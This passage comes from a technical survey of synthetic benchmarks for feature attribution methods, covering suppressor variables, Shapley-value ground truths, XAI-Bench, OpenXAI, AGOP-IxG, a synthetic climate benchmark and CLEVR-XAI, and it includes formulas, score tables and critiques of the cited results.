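Wilming and colleagues built this idea into a benchmark, which they first released in 2021 and revised in 2023. Each input is an 8×8 image with three components:

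x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

The label y is 1 or −1. The signal pattern a has blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength ρ is random and unrelated to the label. The last term, η, is noise with random correlations between pixels. Because signal and distractor overlap in the upper left, a good classifier uses the upper right corner to estimate the distractor and subtract it. The ground-truth mask contains only the signal pixels, so any attribution to the right half of the image counts as an error.

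The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, from λ₁ = 0 to λ₁ = 0.08. On 800 images from each dataset, they trained two versions of linear logistic regression, including a single-layer neural network for methods such as LRP. Accuracy on the remaining images rose from chance to nearly perfect as the signal grew stronger.

They scored the absolute attributions by AUROC and by precision at a threshold that excludes at least 90% of the irrelevant pixels. Like mass accuracy, the precision measure is lenient about relevant pixels with low scores. The methods fell into three groups:

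- The activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution approached perfect scores at the strongest signal.
- SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did moderately well.
- LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values and measure the loss of performance levelled off at a median AUROC of about 0.6. Anchors, which looks for a small set of features that keeps the prediction stable, also did badly.

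The shuffling methods and LRP even assigned much less importance to the lower left corner, which contains only signal, than to the upper right corner, which contains only distractor.

The four best methods are closely related. For a linear network, PatternNet is the same as the activation pattern. FIRM measures how much the expected output varies with one feature, and under the benchmark's assumptions it differs from the pattern only in the scale of each feature. PatternAttribution multiplies the pattern by the weights. The benchmark counts a pixel as relevant if it varies with the label, and the pattern measures how each pixel varies with the output of an accurate model, so the near-perfect scores mostly follow from these definitions. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also have a weakness as local methods. Their maps for a single image closely matched their global maps and barely resembled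 the image, which suggests that the training data largely determined the maps.

### Formulas for the two-feature case

Simulations leave open whether a different setting would have rescued a method. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, therefore derived the attributions by hand. Their informative feature is the label plus noise with standard deviation σ₁. Their suppressor is noise with standard deviation σ₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The weights of the best classifier are in the ratio

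w₂ / w₁ = −c·σ₁/σ₂

In an illustrative example with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. In other settings it is more than twice as large. Keeping only the highest-ranked features therefore does not reliably remove suppressors.

The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor whenever c is not zero. (The printed formula for integrated gradients contains squares that a linear model cannot produce. The correct value is the weight times the distance from the baseline, which leads to the same conclusion.) Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision, also change the suppressor.

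The activation pattern and FIRM give the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero. So do M-plots, which show the average output among examples with a given value of one feature. All three methods use the correlations in the data, but this does not guarantee an attribution of zero. Observational SHAP also uses them and still gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution.

The same calculation applies to tests of faithfulness such as pixel flipping, which removes features and measures how much the model's performance falls. Removing the suppressor makes predictions worse, so an attribution scores higher if it assigns importance to the suppressor.

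### XAI-TRIS: from linear to non-linear images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, added three non-linear tasks, enlarged the images to 64×64 pixels, and used 40,000 images per dataset. The classes differ in their tetrominoes (the four-block shapes from Tetris), one shaped like a T and the other like an L.

| Task | How the classes differ | Accuracy with smoothed noise, fully connected / convolutional network |
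|---|---|---|
| LIN | T in the upper left or L in the lower right, added to the background | 100.0% / 99.9% |
| MULT | The same shapes, multiplied with the background | 89.2% / 98.5% |
| RIGID | T or L at a random position and rotation | 99.5% / 100.0% |
| XOR | Both shapes, with equal signs or with opposite signs | 100.0% / 100.0% |

Each task has three backgrounds: noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, the same noise after smoothing, and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing creates suppressors. A background pixel beside a tetromino contains no information about the class, but it shares noise with the tetromino's pixels, so a model can use it to remove that noise. A watermark over an object in a photograph could play the same role, and *Feature salience* (2026), from the same group, tested this possibility.

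Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with four trivial baselines: random values, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors. Their main measures were mass accuracy and the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the attribution onto the mask. They published the scores mostly as box plots, which show how the methods rank against the baselines more clearly than how large the differences are. Many popular methods often did not significantly outperform random values or edge detection. With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method on RIGID and XOR. No method was best on every task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on LIN and best on XOR, where the shapes stay in place, but worse on RIGID, where the shapes move.

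An edge detector has no access to the model, so it cannot succeed by explaining the model well. Smoothing leaves few sharp edges in the background, which makes the outline of a tetromino stand out, so part of the score measures how visible the shape is. Random values also get a much lower mass accuracy on RIGID than on LIN, MULT and XOR, because the relevant shapes cover only 64 of the 4,096 pixels in RIGID and 512 in the other three, before blurring widens them slightly.

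Most methods scored worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. However, they also adjusted the strength of the shapes so that the models could learn each task. In RIGID, the shape had a weight of 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise, so the fainter shape may explain part of the drop. The XOR comparison is cleaner because the weight was 0.1 for both.

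In the XOR task, each tetromino is positive or negative equally often in both classes, so each pixel on its own is independent of the label. Only the combination of the two shapes reveals the class. If relevance required each pixel to be associated with the label on its own, the image would have no relevant pixels. Clark and colleagues avoid this result by also counting features as relevant if they determine the label by construction.

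Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried to remove the suppressors before training. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. They applied five whitening or related techniques to 8×8 versions of the images and trained new models on the results. Three techniques brought the average scores almost to the level for independent noise, but the gains varied widely between attribution methods and model types. Whitening also cannot help explain a model already in use, because it requires training a new one on the transformed inputs.

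### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the activation pattern to single predictions of non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with the linear model that LIME or a similar method fits around an input. It applies this linear model to real training examples, giving more weight to those near the input, and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output. The attribution is

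aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where ỹ is the output of the linear model and λ limits the size of the scores.

They illustrate it with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The target is the sign of s₁s₂, and the ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂. The gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1 it is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x₃ gets the highest score. The covariance of x₃ with the linear model's output is proportional to s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂) = 0, so PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero.

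That derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, although the method gives more weight to nearby examples. In a very narrow neighbourhood with Gaussian weighting, the features become almost uncorrelated and vary by similar amounts. The pattern is then proportional to the original linear weights, and the suppressor again gets a nonzero score. How well the method works therefore depends on the width of the neighbourhood.

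To choose the width and other settings, Gjølbye and colleagues tried 200 combinations for each dataset and model and kept the one whose attributions came closest to the correct masks on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune this way and LIME had one, while the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and the edge filters had none. The results therefore show PatternLocal's best-case performance.

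With these settings, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on XOR and RIGID, except on RIGID with smoothed noise, where it did no better than the edge filters and sometimes did worse. The most direct evidence about suppressors comes from a smaller experiment on 8×8 XOR images, in which smoothed noise gradually replaced independent noise while the strength of the shapes stayed constant. Every other method got worse, but PatternLocal remained stable.

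They also ran tests on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the task was to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME scored superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each pair in the table gives the earth mover's distance, followed by the share of attribution outside the lesions. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Whole map | Only scores above 0.9 |
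|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 / 0.969 | 0.102 / 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 / 0.971 | 0.196 / 0.976 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 / 0.950 | 0.276 / 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 / 0.894 | 0.166 / 0.538 |

PatternLocal did worse than an edge filter on the whole map. It had the lowest distance only after the researchers discarded all but the highest scores. Even then, integrated gradients put less of its attribution outside the lesions on average, though the results for integrated gradients varied greatly between images. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the thresholded comparison more realistic because people look mainly at the most important regions. The full results do not support their claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

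### The case for requiring an association with the target

Haufe and colleagues want to require that attribution methods give x₂ zero importance. They say a method has the statistical association property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. They call this property necessary but not sufficient, and argue that three common uses of attributions depend on it.

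The first use of feature attributions is to diagnose a model. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and a model uses age to correct for the normal rise in blood pressure over a lifetime. A doctor who sees a high score for age may reject a sound model. In hiring, a high score for sex may mean that the model favours one sex, or that it uses sex to remove a difference between the sexes from another feature, and an auditor can't tell which from the attribution alone.

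In scientific discovery, a suppressor can lead researchers to investigate a variable that has no relation to the disease they are studying. Interventions can also fail, because changing x₂ may alter the model's output but does not affect the target.

Their argument also applies to methods that use only the model. The weights (1, −1) can cancel noise when the features are correlated, but would combine two separate pieces of information about the target if the features were independent. A method that uses only the weights returns the same attribution in both cases, although the features play different roles.

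Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how easily a user could draw the wrong conclusion. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. Take two patients with a reading of 130. For one who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates, the formula predicts 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so the patient is probably healthy. For one who ate 10 grams, it predicts 89 and 129, which points to diabetes. A large breakfast correctly lowers the predicted risk, and its Shapley value is negative. Someone who took that value as a fact about the disease would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

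### The case for showing what the model uses

The opposing view is that x₂ should receive a nonzero attribution because the model's output depends on it. The model computes x₁ − x₂, so raising x₂ by one lowers the output by one. If the sensor for x₂ failed and always returned 0, the model would output s + d. With the variances used earlier, its mean squared error would rise from 0 to 1, no better than always answering 0. An attribution of zero for x₂ would hide this dependence from the people responsible for the model.

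Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as dividing one prediction among its features, and distinguish it from causal effects. By that definition, x₂ should score −2, because the output is 3 − 2, not 3. The axioms for integrated gradients include a related requirement. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The two-feature model returns 1 for (3, 2) and 3 for (3, 0), so this axiom requires a non-zero score for x₂. The statistical association property forbids one, so no method that uses such a baseline can satisfy both.

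Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "changing x₂". If the distractor changes in the real world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a nearly identical example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If someone edits only the number entered for x₂, the output changes. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this second meaning for Shapley values. They argue that a dropped feature should be given values drawn independently of the other features, which is interventional SHAP and gives x₂ its −2. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does not separate real-world features from model inputs, and it includes the causal relations between features in the attribution.

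The debate over Shapley values has mostly concerned the reverse of a suppressor, a feature that the model does not use but that is correlated with features it does use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes two views. Adler and colleagues think such a feature should get credit for the information it contains, while Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model does not use.

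In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on data from a health survey of 25,535 people. The model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but did not use body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero importance. Observational SHAP gave it some importance because it is correlated with the features in the model.

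They argue that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the purpose, and they tested each on a task where they expected it to do better. To test interventional SHAP, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional SHAP. To test observational SHAP, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. Observational SHAP found more of the 40 genes in a sparse linear model because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

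The loan test largely repeats the definition of interventional SHAP, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly that feature's SHAP value. The gene test scores attributions by how well they match the process that generated the data. The results therefore show what each version measures but cannot settle which is correct in general. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attributions should be true to the model in most applications, because the usual goal is to explain the model.

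Observational SHAP is "true to the data" but does not meet Haufe and colleagues' criterion either, because it gives x₂ a score of −0.25 in the two-feature example. The activation pattern gives x₂ zero, but it would also give credit to an unused feature that varied with the output. A benchmark therefore has to specify separately how it treats useful features that are unrelated to the target and related features that the model ignores.

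### Which definition serves which purpose

Model-based truth suits questions about the model's behaviour. A developer removing unused inputs needs to know that the model relies on x₂, and a loan applicant who wants a different decision needs to know which entries on the form would change it. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, but they object to treating that list as information about the disease, the applicant or the world.

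Data-based truth suits a scientist looking for variables related to the target, or a doctor who wants to compare a model with medical knowledge. But the definition has to allow for interactions. Martin and Haufe concede that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, and give the example of a target that is the product of two independent features. If the features take the values 1 and −1, each alone carries no information about the target, as in XOR, but together they determine it. The example does not work with the values they print, 0 and 1.

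Neither definition is enough for choosing an intervention. A symptom is associated with a disease and helps a model predict it, but treating the symptom may leave the disease unchanged. A score is also not enough in the hiring example, because someone has to find out what sex contributes to the prediction and why.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values add the missing causal information by measuring the importance of one feature while setting the others by intervention instead of observing them. In the breakfast example, carbohydrates get zero importance and glucose is credited with the more accurate reading. In a second simulated example, ordinary Shapley values wrongly suggested that a high body mass index lowers the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign. The method requires a causal graph, which researchers rarely know for real data, and computing the values exactly takes two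 fitted models for every pairing of a feature with a set of other features. It also assumes that a feature means the same thing in every example, which is not true of pixels in ordinary photographs.

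## Tables generated from a formula

The suppressor benchmarks divide features into those that should receive importance and those that should not. When a formula produces the label, a designer can also calculate how important each feature is for each row of a table. This calculation requires a definition of importance. Every attribution method is also built on such a definition, so a tested method has an advantage if the designer chooses the one it uses.

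### Three answers from one formula

Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂

at the input (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 6 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

| Definition of importance | x₁ | x₂ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 4 | x₂ |
| Occlusion | 6 | 4 | x₁ |
| Shapley value | 4 | 2 | x₁ |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 2 | x₁ |

The gradient is 1 + 2x₂ = 3 for x₁ and 2x₁ = 4 for x₂. Setting x₁ to zero removes the whole output of 6, while setting x₂ to zero removes only the 4 that comes from the product. For the Shapley value, x₁ adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, for an average of 4. The feature x₂ adds 0 or 4, for an average of 2. Integrated gradients gives the same values. Between the baseline and the input, the gradient for x₁ rises from 1 to 3 and the gradient for x₂ from 0 to 4. Both average 2, and multiplying by the changes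 in the inputs, 2 and 1, gives 4 and 2.

All of these answers are correct, because each method defines importance differently. With two features, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, so a benchmark that used the gradient as its ground truth would give exact Shapley values the worst possible score, and vice versa.

Real benchmarks involve this kind of choice. For example, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the formula for occlusion when they remove a part of the input to find its true importance.

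### XAI-Bench and exact Shapley values

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library whose main ground truth is the Shapley value. To calculate one, an evaluator needs the model's expected output when only some of the features are known. Real tables rarely contain enough similar rows to estimate this for every combination of features. XAI-Bench draws its features from known distributions, usually a multivariate Gaussian, so the evaluator can calculate the distribution of the missing features given the known ones.

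For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, x₁ has mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ² once x₂ is known. (The general formula in the paper has a plus sign in place of this minus sign, which would make x₁ less certain once x₂ is known.) Suppose ρ is 0.5, the input is (2, 2) and the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. If x₁ is revealed first, the expected output rises from 0 to 2, and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ is revealed first, the expected output rises from 0 to 1, and x₁ adds the other 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

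These are observational Shapley values, which credit x₂ because it helps predict x₁. The interventional values are (2, 0). XAI-Bench can compute both, but its standard definition is observational. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley benchmarks, notes that Shapley values have a different definition for each way of filling in the missing features.

Most XAI-Bench labels are a sum of one function per feature. In the non-linear dataset with five features, the label before scaling is

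sin(x₁) + |x₂| + x₃² + exp(x₄)

and x₅ has no effect. Other datasets use a weighted sum or step functions, and one reverses the order of the weights when the features add up to a negative number. Liu and colleagues trained models on 1,000 rows and explained 100 test rows. Their main alignment score is the Pearson correlation between the attributions and the Shapley values of the trained model. The ground truth thus follows any mistakes the model makes, but it also depends on the correlations in the data.

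The table gives average results over ten trials for a neural network trained on the non-linear dataset, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features.

| Method | Shapley truth | Removal | Removal with retraining | Monotonicity | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.465 | 0.550 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.455 | 0.537 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.432 | 0.517 | 0.053 |
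| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.432 | 0.543 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.365 | 0.535 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.329 | 0.562 | 0.126 |
| Random | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.380 | 0.525 | 0.114 |

The removal measure, which Liu and colleagues call faithfulness, is the correlation between the features' attributions and the change in output when each feature is removed. The next column uses the same measure but retrains the model after each removal. Monotonicity measures whether features added in order of importance have effects that follow that order. Infidelity compares the change in output when noise is added to the input with the change that the attributions imply.

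SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates how the features depend on one another, whereas the standard implementation assumes that they are independent. SHAPR estimates observational Shapley values, which also serve as the ground truth here. Its lead over SHAP is good evidence that it estimates these values well, but it cannot show that people should want them.

BreakDown has the lowest score on the Shapley truth and the highest on monotonicity. It repeatedly chooses the feature with the greatest effect on the output, which suits a measure based on adding features in order. Its high monotonicity score means little, because random attributions score 0.525 and the standard deviations are about 0.02. L2X, which learns to select informative features, probably did worse because the training set was small, whereas its original version used a million examples.

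Liu and colleagues also built artificial copies of real datasets. For a table of 4,898 wines, they measured the correlations among 11 chemical properties, generated Gaussian features with the same correlations and labelled each artificial wine according to the most similar real ones. With a decision tree as the model, SHAPR again scored highest against the true Shapley values, with 0.945. It came last on removal with retraining, with 0.549, well below the 0.698 for random attributions. MAPLE came first on that measure, with 0.818.

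Zhuo and Ge (2024) found a similar reversal when they tested IG², their variant of integrated gradients, on XAI-Bench. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, had the highest correlation with the Shapley truth, at 0.901 against 0.833 for IG², a result they called unsurprising. On the removal measure, KernelSHAP scored 0.370 and IG² scored 0.610. The score of ordinary integrated gradients on the Shapley truth rose from 0.714 with a baseline of zero to 0.814 with baselines taken from the data.

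Correlation between features makes the scores harder to interpret. On the linear dataset, most methods scored above 0.9 on the removal measure when the features were independent. At a correlation of 0.99, LIME's score fell by up to 90%. Some of that fall probably comes from the measure itself. When features are almost interchangeable, the others predict a missing feature nearly perfectly, so removing it hardly changes the output, even if the model gives it a large weight.

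Researchers still use the library. On three XAI-Bench datasets, *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compares LIME, SHAP and random scores with the explanations of a network designed to be interpretable.

### OpenXAI and its Gaussian clusters

When features are correlated, an accurate model may not use the ones in the labelling formula. *OpenXAI* tries to avoid this problem with SynthGauss, a data generator that makes the features independent. It places 5,000 points with 20 features in 10 well-separated Gaussian clusters, each with its own labelling rule. The generator includes each feature in a cluster's rule with probability 0.25 and draws its weight from between −1 and 1. A typical rule therefore uses about five features. The mask of included features is the ground truth for every point in the cluster.

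*OpenXAI* includes a theorem that, on such data, the most accurate possible model will follow the true explanation in every cluster. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model ranked the features differently from the labelling rule, another model that ranked them correctly would be more accurate. *XAI-Units* objects that the theorem offers no guarantee for the imperfect models that training produces. The objection applies to OpenXAI's own models, a logistic regression and a neural network, which reach accuracies of 81.8% and 90.3% on the synthetic data. The logistic regression has one set of coefficients for the whole table, so it cannot follow ten different rules.

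The centre of the third cluster has a value of 6 for x₃ and 0 for every other feature, so a model must use x₃ to determine which rule applies. If that rule leaves x₃ out, the mask marks x₃ as irrelevant. This is correct for small changes within the cluster, but replacing x₃ with zero would move the point out of the cluster and could change the prediction. Gradients and occlusion could therefore disagree about x₃ even for an ideal model.

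In practice, the published scores avoid these problems because they do not use the masks. *OpenXAI* reports agreement with a ground truth only for logistic regression, and takes the model's coefficients as the truth. These are the results on the synthetic data:

| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
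| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.822 | 0.433 | 0.973 |
| Input times gradient | 0.555 | 0.210 | 0.895 |
| SHAP | 0.544 | 0.181 | 0.868 |
| Random | 0.155 | 0.052 | 0.008 |

The perfect scores follow from the definition, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients at every point. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which leaves the proportions unchanged. Integrated gradients would normally have scored lower, but the toolkit's settings turn off the step that multiplies by the change in each input.

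SHAP and input times gradient lose points because they include feature values. Suppose the coefficients are (2, −1) and a row has the values (0.1, 0.9). The first feature has the larger coefficient, but the contributions to the score are 0.2 and −0.9, so the second feature affected this prediction more. Someone who wants to know why a particular applicant received a low score probably wants the contributions, which this benchmark counts as wrong.

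A second test in the toolkit, which needs no ground truth, adds a little noise to the top-ranked features and measures how far the prediction moves. This test also favours features with steep slopes over features with large contributions, so the gradient's good result on it is not independent support.

### The AGOP-IxG benchmark

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) introduces an attribution method and three tasks for testing it. Each task has 20 features, three classes and 5,000 rows. A formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after some random noise is added.

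- In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five features, and the other 15 features are noise. The trained network's accuracy is 92.1%.
- The sparse non-linear task also uses five features, in scores such as sin(x₀) + x₁². Accuracy is 85.1%.
- The interaction task uses six features in the scores x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄. Accuracy is 84.0%.

For the linear task, a feature's true importance is the size of its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. For the other two tasks, Katakam calculates the derivative of the true score numerically and multiplies it by the feature's value. All three definitions amount to input times gradient, applied to the true formula.

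The choice of attribution formula affects how the features rank. For the score x₀x₁ + x₂ at x₀ = 2, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.5, input times gradient gives (2, 2, 1.5), so x₂ is the least important feature. Shapley values with a zero baseline are (1, 1, 1.5), which makes x₂ the most important. If the ground truth is input times gradient, a method that returned exact Shapley values would lose points for splitting the product between x₀ and x₁.

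AGOP-IxG is a form of input times gradient. It first collects the network's gradients on the training data and finds the directions in which they tend to be large. It then strengthens those directions in the gradient for the row being explained and drops the weakest ones. The table shows the average rank correlation with the truth, then the share of attribution given to noise features, where lower is better. Katakam averaged the results over four runs, using only rows that the network classified correctly.

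| Method | Linear | Sparse non-linear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.526 |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.629 |

Plain input times gradient has the lowest rank correlation on the linear task and the second lowest on the other two, even though it shares its definition with the ground truth. The ground truth uses the slope of the formula, while the method uses the slope of a network that fitted every training label, including those changed by noise, and such a network can have erratic slopes. SHAP compares each row with 200 others, which probably smooths out some of the irregularity. AGOP-IxG filters it using information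 from the whole training set, which is easy here because the same noise features are useless in every row. Tables in which different features matter for different rows would be a harder test.

The labels also don't fully determine the ground truth. Each label depends only on which score is highest, so subtracting x₂ from all three scores in the interaction task changes no label. The first score then becomes x₀x₁, and x₂ has no importance for that class. Because both versions of the scores produce the same data, even a perfect explanation of a perfect classifier could disagree with the ground truth from Katakam's version.

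The rank correlations look low partly because of ties. In the linear task, 15 noise features share a true importance of zero. A method that ranked the five relevant features perfectly but gave the noise features scores that differed slightly from one another could reach only about 0.76, so AGOP-IxG's 0.707 is close to the maximum. In the interaction task, that maximum is 0.62 or 0.70, depending on the class.

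Katakam also compared the methods on two real tables, for income and credit default, by removing the top features and retraining the network. All five methods scored within 0.01 of one another on each table. AGOP-IxG ranked last on income and third on credit default.

### Additive functions

The definitions disagree about f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ mainly because of the product. A designer can avoid that source of disagreement with an additive function, in which each feature makes its own separate contribution:

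F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d)

Replacing xᵢ with its baseline value bᵢ changes only one term, so occlusion gives Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(bᵢ). The Shapley value is the same because adding the feature produces the same change whichever other features are already present. Integrated gradients also gives this difference, because it adds up the slope of Cᵢ between bᵢ and xᵢ. All three results hold however curved the individual functions are.

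This is only a partial remedy, because the three methods must share a baseline and the gradient still measures a different quantity. For C(x) = x² at x = 3 with a zero baseline, the contribution is 9, the gradient is 6 and input times gradient is 18. Observational Shapley values also differ whenever the features are correlated, even for an additive function such as the model in the XAI-Bench example, which returns x₁.

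### A synthetic climate

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, used an additive function to build a benchmark for climate research. The task imitates predicting one region's climate from sea surface temperatures around the world. Each input is a map of 458 grid points, spaced 10 degrees apart, and each value is the temperature at that point minus its seasonal average. The researchers generated a million maps from a Gaussian distribution with the same correlations between grid points as real monthly observations.

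Every grid point has its own function Cᵢ, made of straight segments that meet at five break points. One break point is always at zero, where the function is also zero. The slopes are random but follow the observed correlations, so neighbouring points respond to temperature in similar ways. The regional climate is the sum of all 458 functions. Zero is a natural baseline because it means an average temperature. The true contribution of each point is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

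Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps and tested it on the other 100,000. The network explained just over 99% of the variance in the test data, while a linear regression explained 65%. They then correlated each attribution map with the map of true contributions.

| Method | One example map | Average over the test maps |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 0.82 | about 0.8 |
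| Occlusion | 0.82 | about 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Input times gradient | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Gradient | −0.08 | about 0 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.10 | about 0 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad had perfect scores on OpenXAI's synthetic data, where SHAP and input times gradient did much worse. The order is reversed here because the ground truth is a contribution instead of a slope. If a grid point has a slope of 2 and is one degree colder than average, its contribution is −2 but its gradient is 2. Temperatures fall above and below average equally often, so the gradient and the contribution have the same sign about half the time, and their correlation averages near zero. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore treat the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, which can still be useful, and not as a failed attribution.

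The benchmark also exposed a fault in a popular variant of LRP that passes back only the positive parts of each neuron's input. All its scores have the same sign as the prediction. In the example map, the prediction was positive, and the method gave the whole Atlantic a positive contribution although the true contribution there was negative. Across the test maps, its scores matched the absolute size of the true contributions better than they matched the positive contributions alone, so the method was mixing positive and negative contributions. For the example map, its correlation with the absolute contributions was about 0.58. Deep Taylor decomposition gave a similar map, but it cannot explain negative predictions.

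Occlusion and integrated gradients would give exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) and score 1 if applied to the true function, so most of the shortfall in their scores of 0.8 must come from the network, even though it predicts almost perfectly. This is probably because neighbouring temperatures rise and fall together, so a network can shift weight from one grid point to the next with little effect on its predictions. Occlusion also sets one point to its average while the surrounding sea stays warm or cold, which produces a map unlike those in the training data.

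The same problem is clearer with the linear regression. For a linear model, input times gradient gives the exact contribution of every feature relative to zero. These attributions had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the ground truth because the regression had learned a different function from the one that generated the data, so the score penalised a correct explanation for the model's errors.

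*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extends the approach to convolutional networks, using synthetic images of shapes that can count for or against the answer. The network classified just over 99% of the test images correctly. According to the paper, any disagreement with the truth at this accuracy should come mostly from the attribution methods. The climate results are a reason for caution, because a network with a similarly good fit still lowered exact methods' correlation with the truth by about a fifth of the maximum.

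### What additivity leaves out

Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that an additive function may not represent more complex physical systems. In their synthetic climate, a warm Pacific has the same effect whether the Indian Ocean is warm or cold. Many real predictions depend on combinations of inputs, such as when a drug is dangerous only if taken with another drug.

Additive benchmarks cannot show whether a method divides credit for a joint effect sensibly, because they contain no joint effects. Occlusion and Shapley values look equally good on them, but at (2, 1) in the first example, the occlusion attributions add up to 10 for an output of 6. A method could also score perfectly on an additive task and still miss a feature that matters only in combination with another. Adding a product term to the formula would test for this, but the designer would again have to decide how much of the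 product belongs to each feature.

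## Rendered scenes with known relevant objects

Some benchmarks don't require dividing a joint effect among features, which is hard to do. In an image with several objects, the designer can mark the objects that the answer depends on and check whether the attribution falls on them. CLEVR-XAI and SMERF, both published in final form in 2022, work this way.

### CLEVR-XAI

Each CLEVR-XAI scene contains 3 to 10 solids on a plain grey floor. Each solid is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. A network answers questions about the scene, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", by choosing from 28 possible answers. A different question about the same scene makes a different object relevant, so an attribution method cannot score well just by highlighting whatever stands out.

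The scenes and questions come from the generator for CLEVR, an earlier dataset for testing visual reasoning. The generator writes each question as a program, a sequence of steps such as "keep the metal objects" or "find the objects of the same size". Running the program on a list of the scene's objects gives the correct answer, and the objects that the steps return provide the masks. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 scenes with 39,761 simple questions, each about one property of one object, and 100,000 complex questions, whose programs have up to 24 steps.

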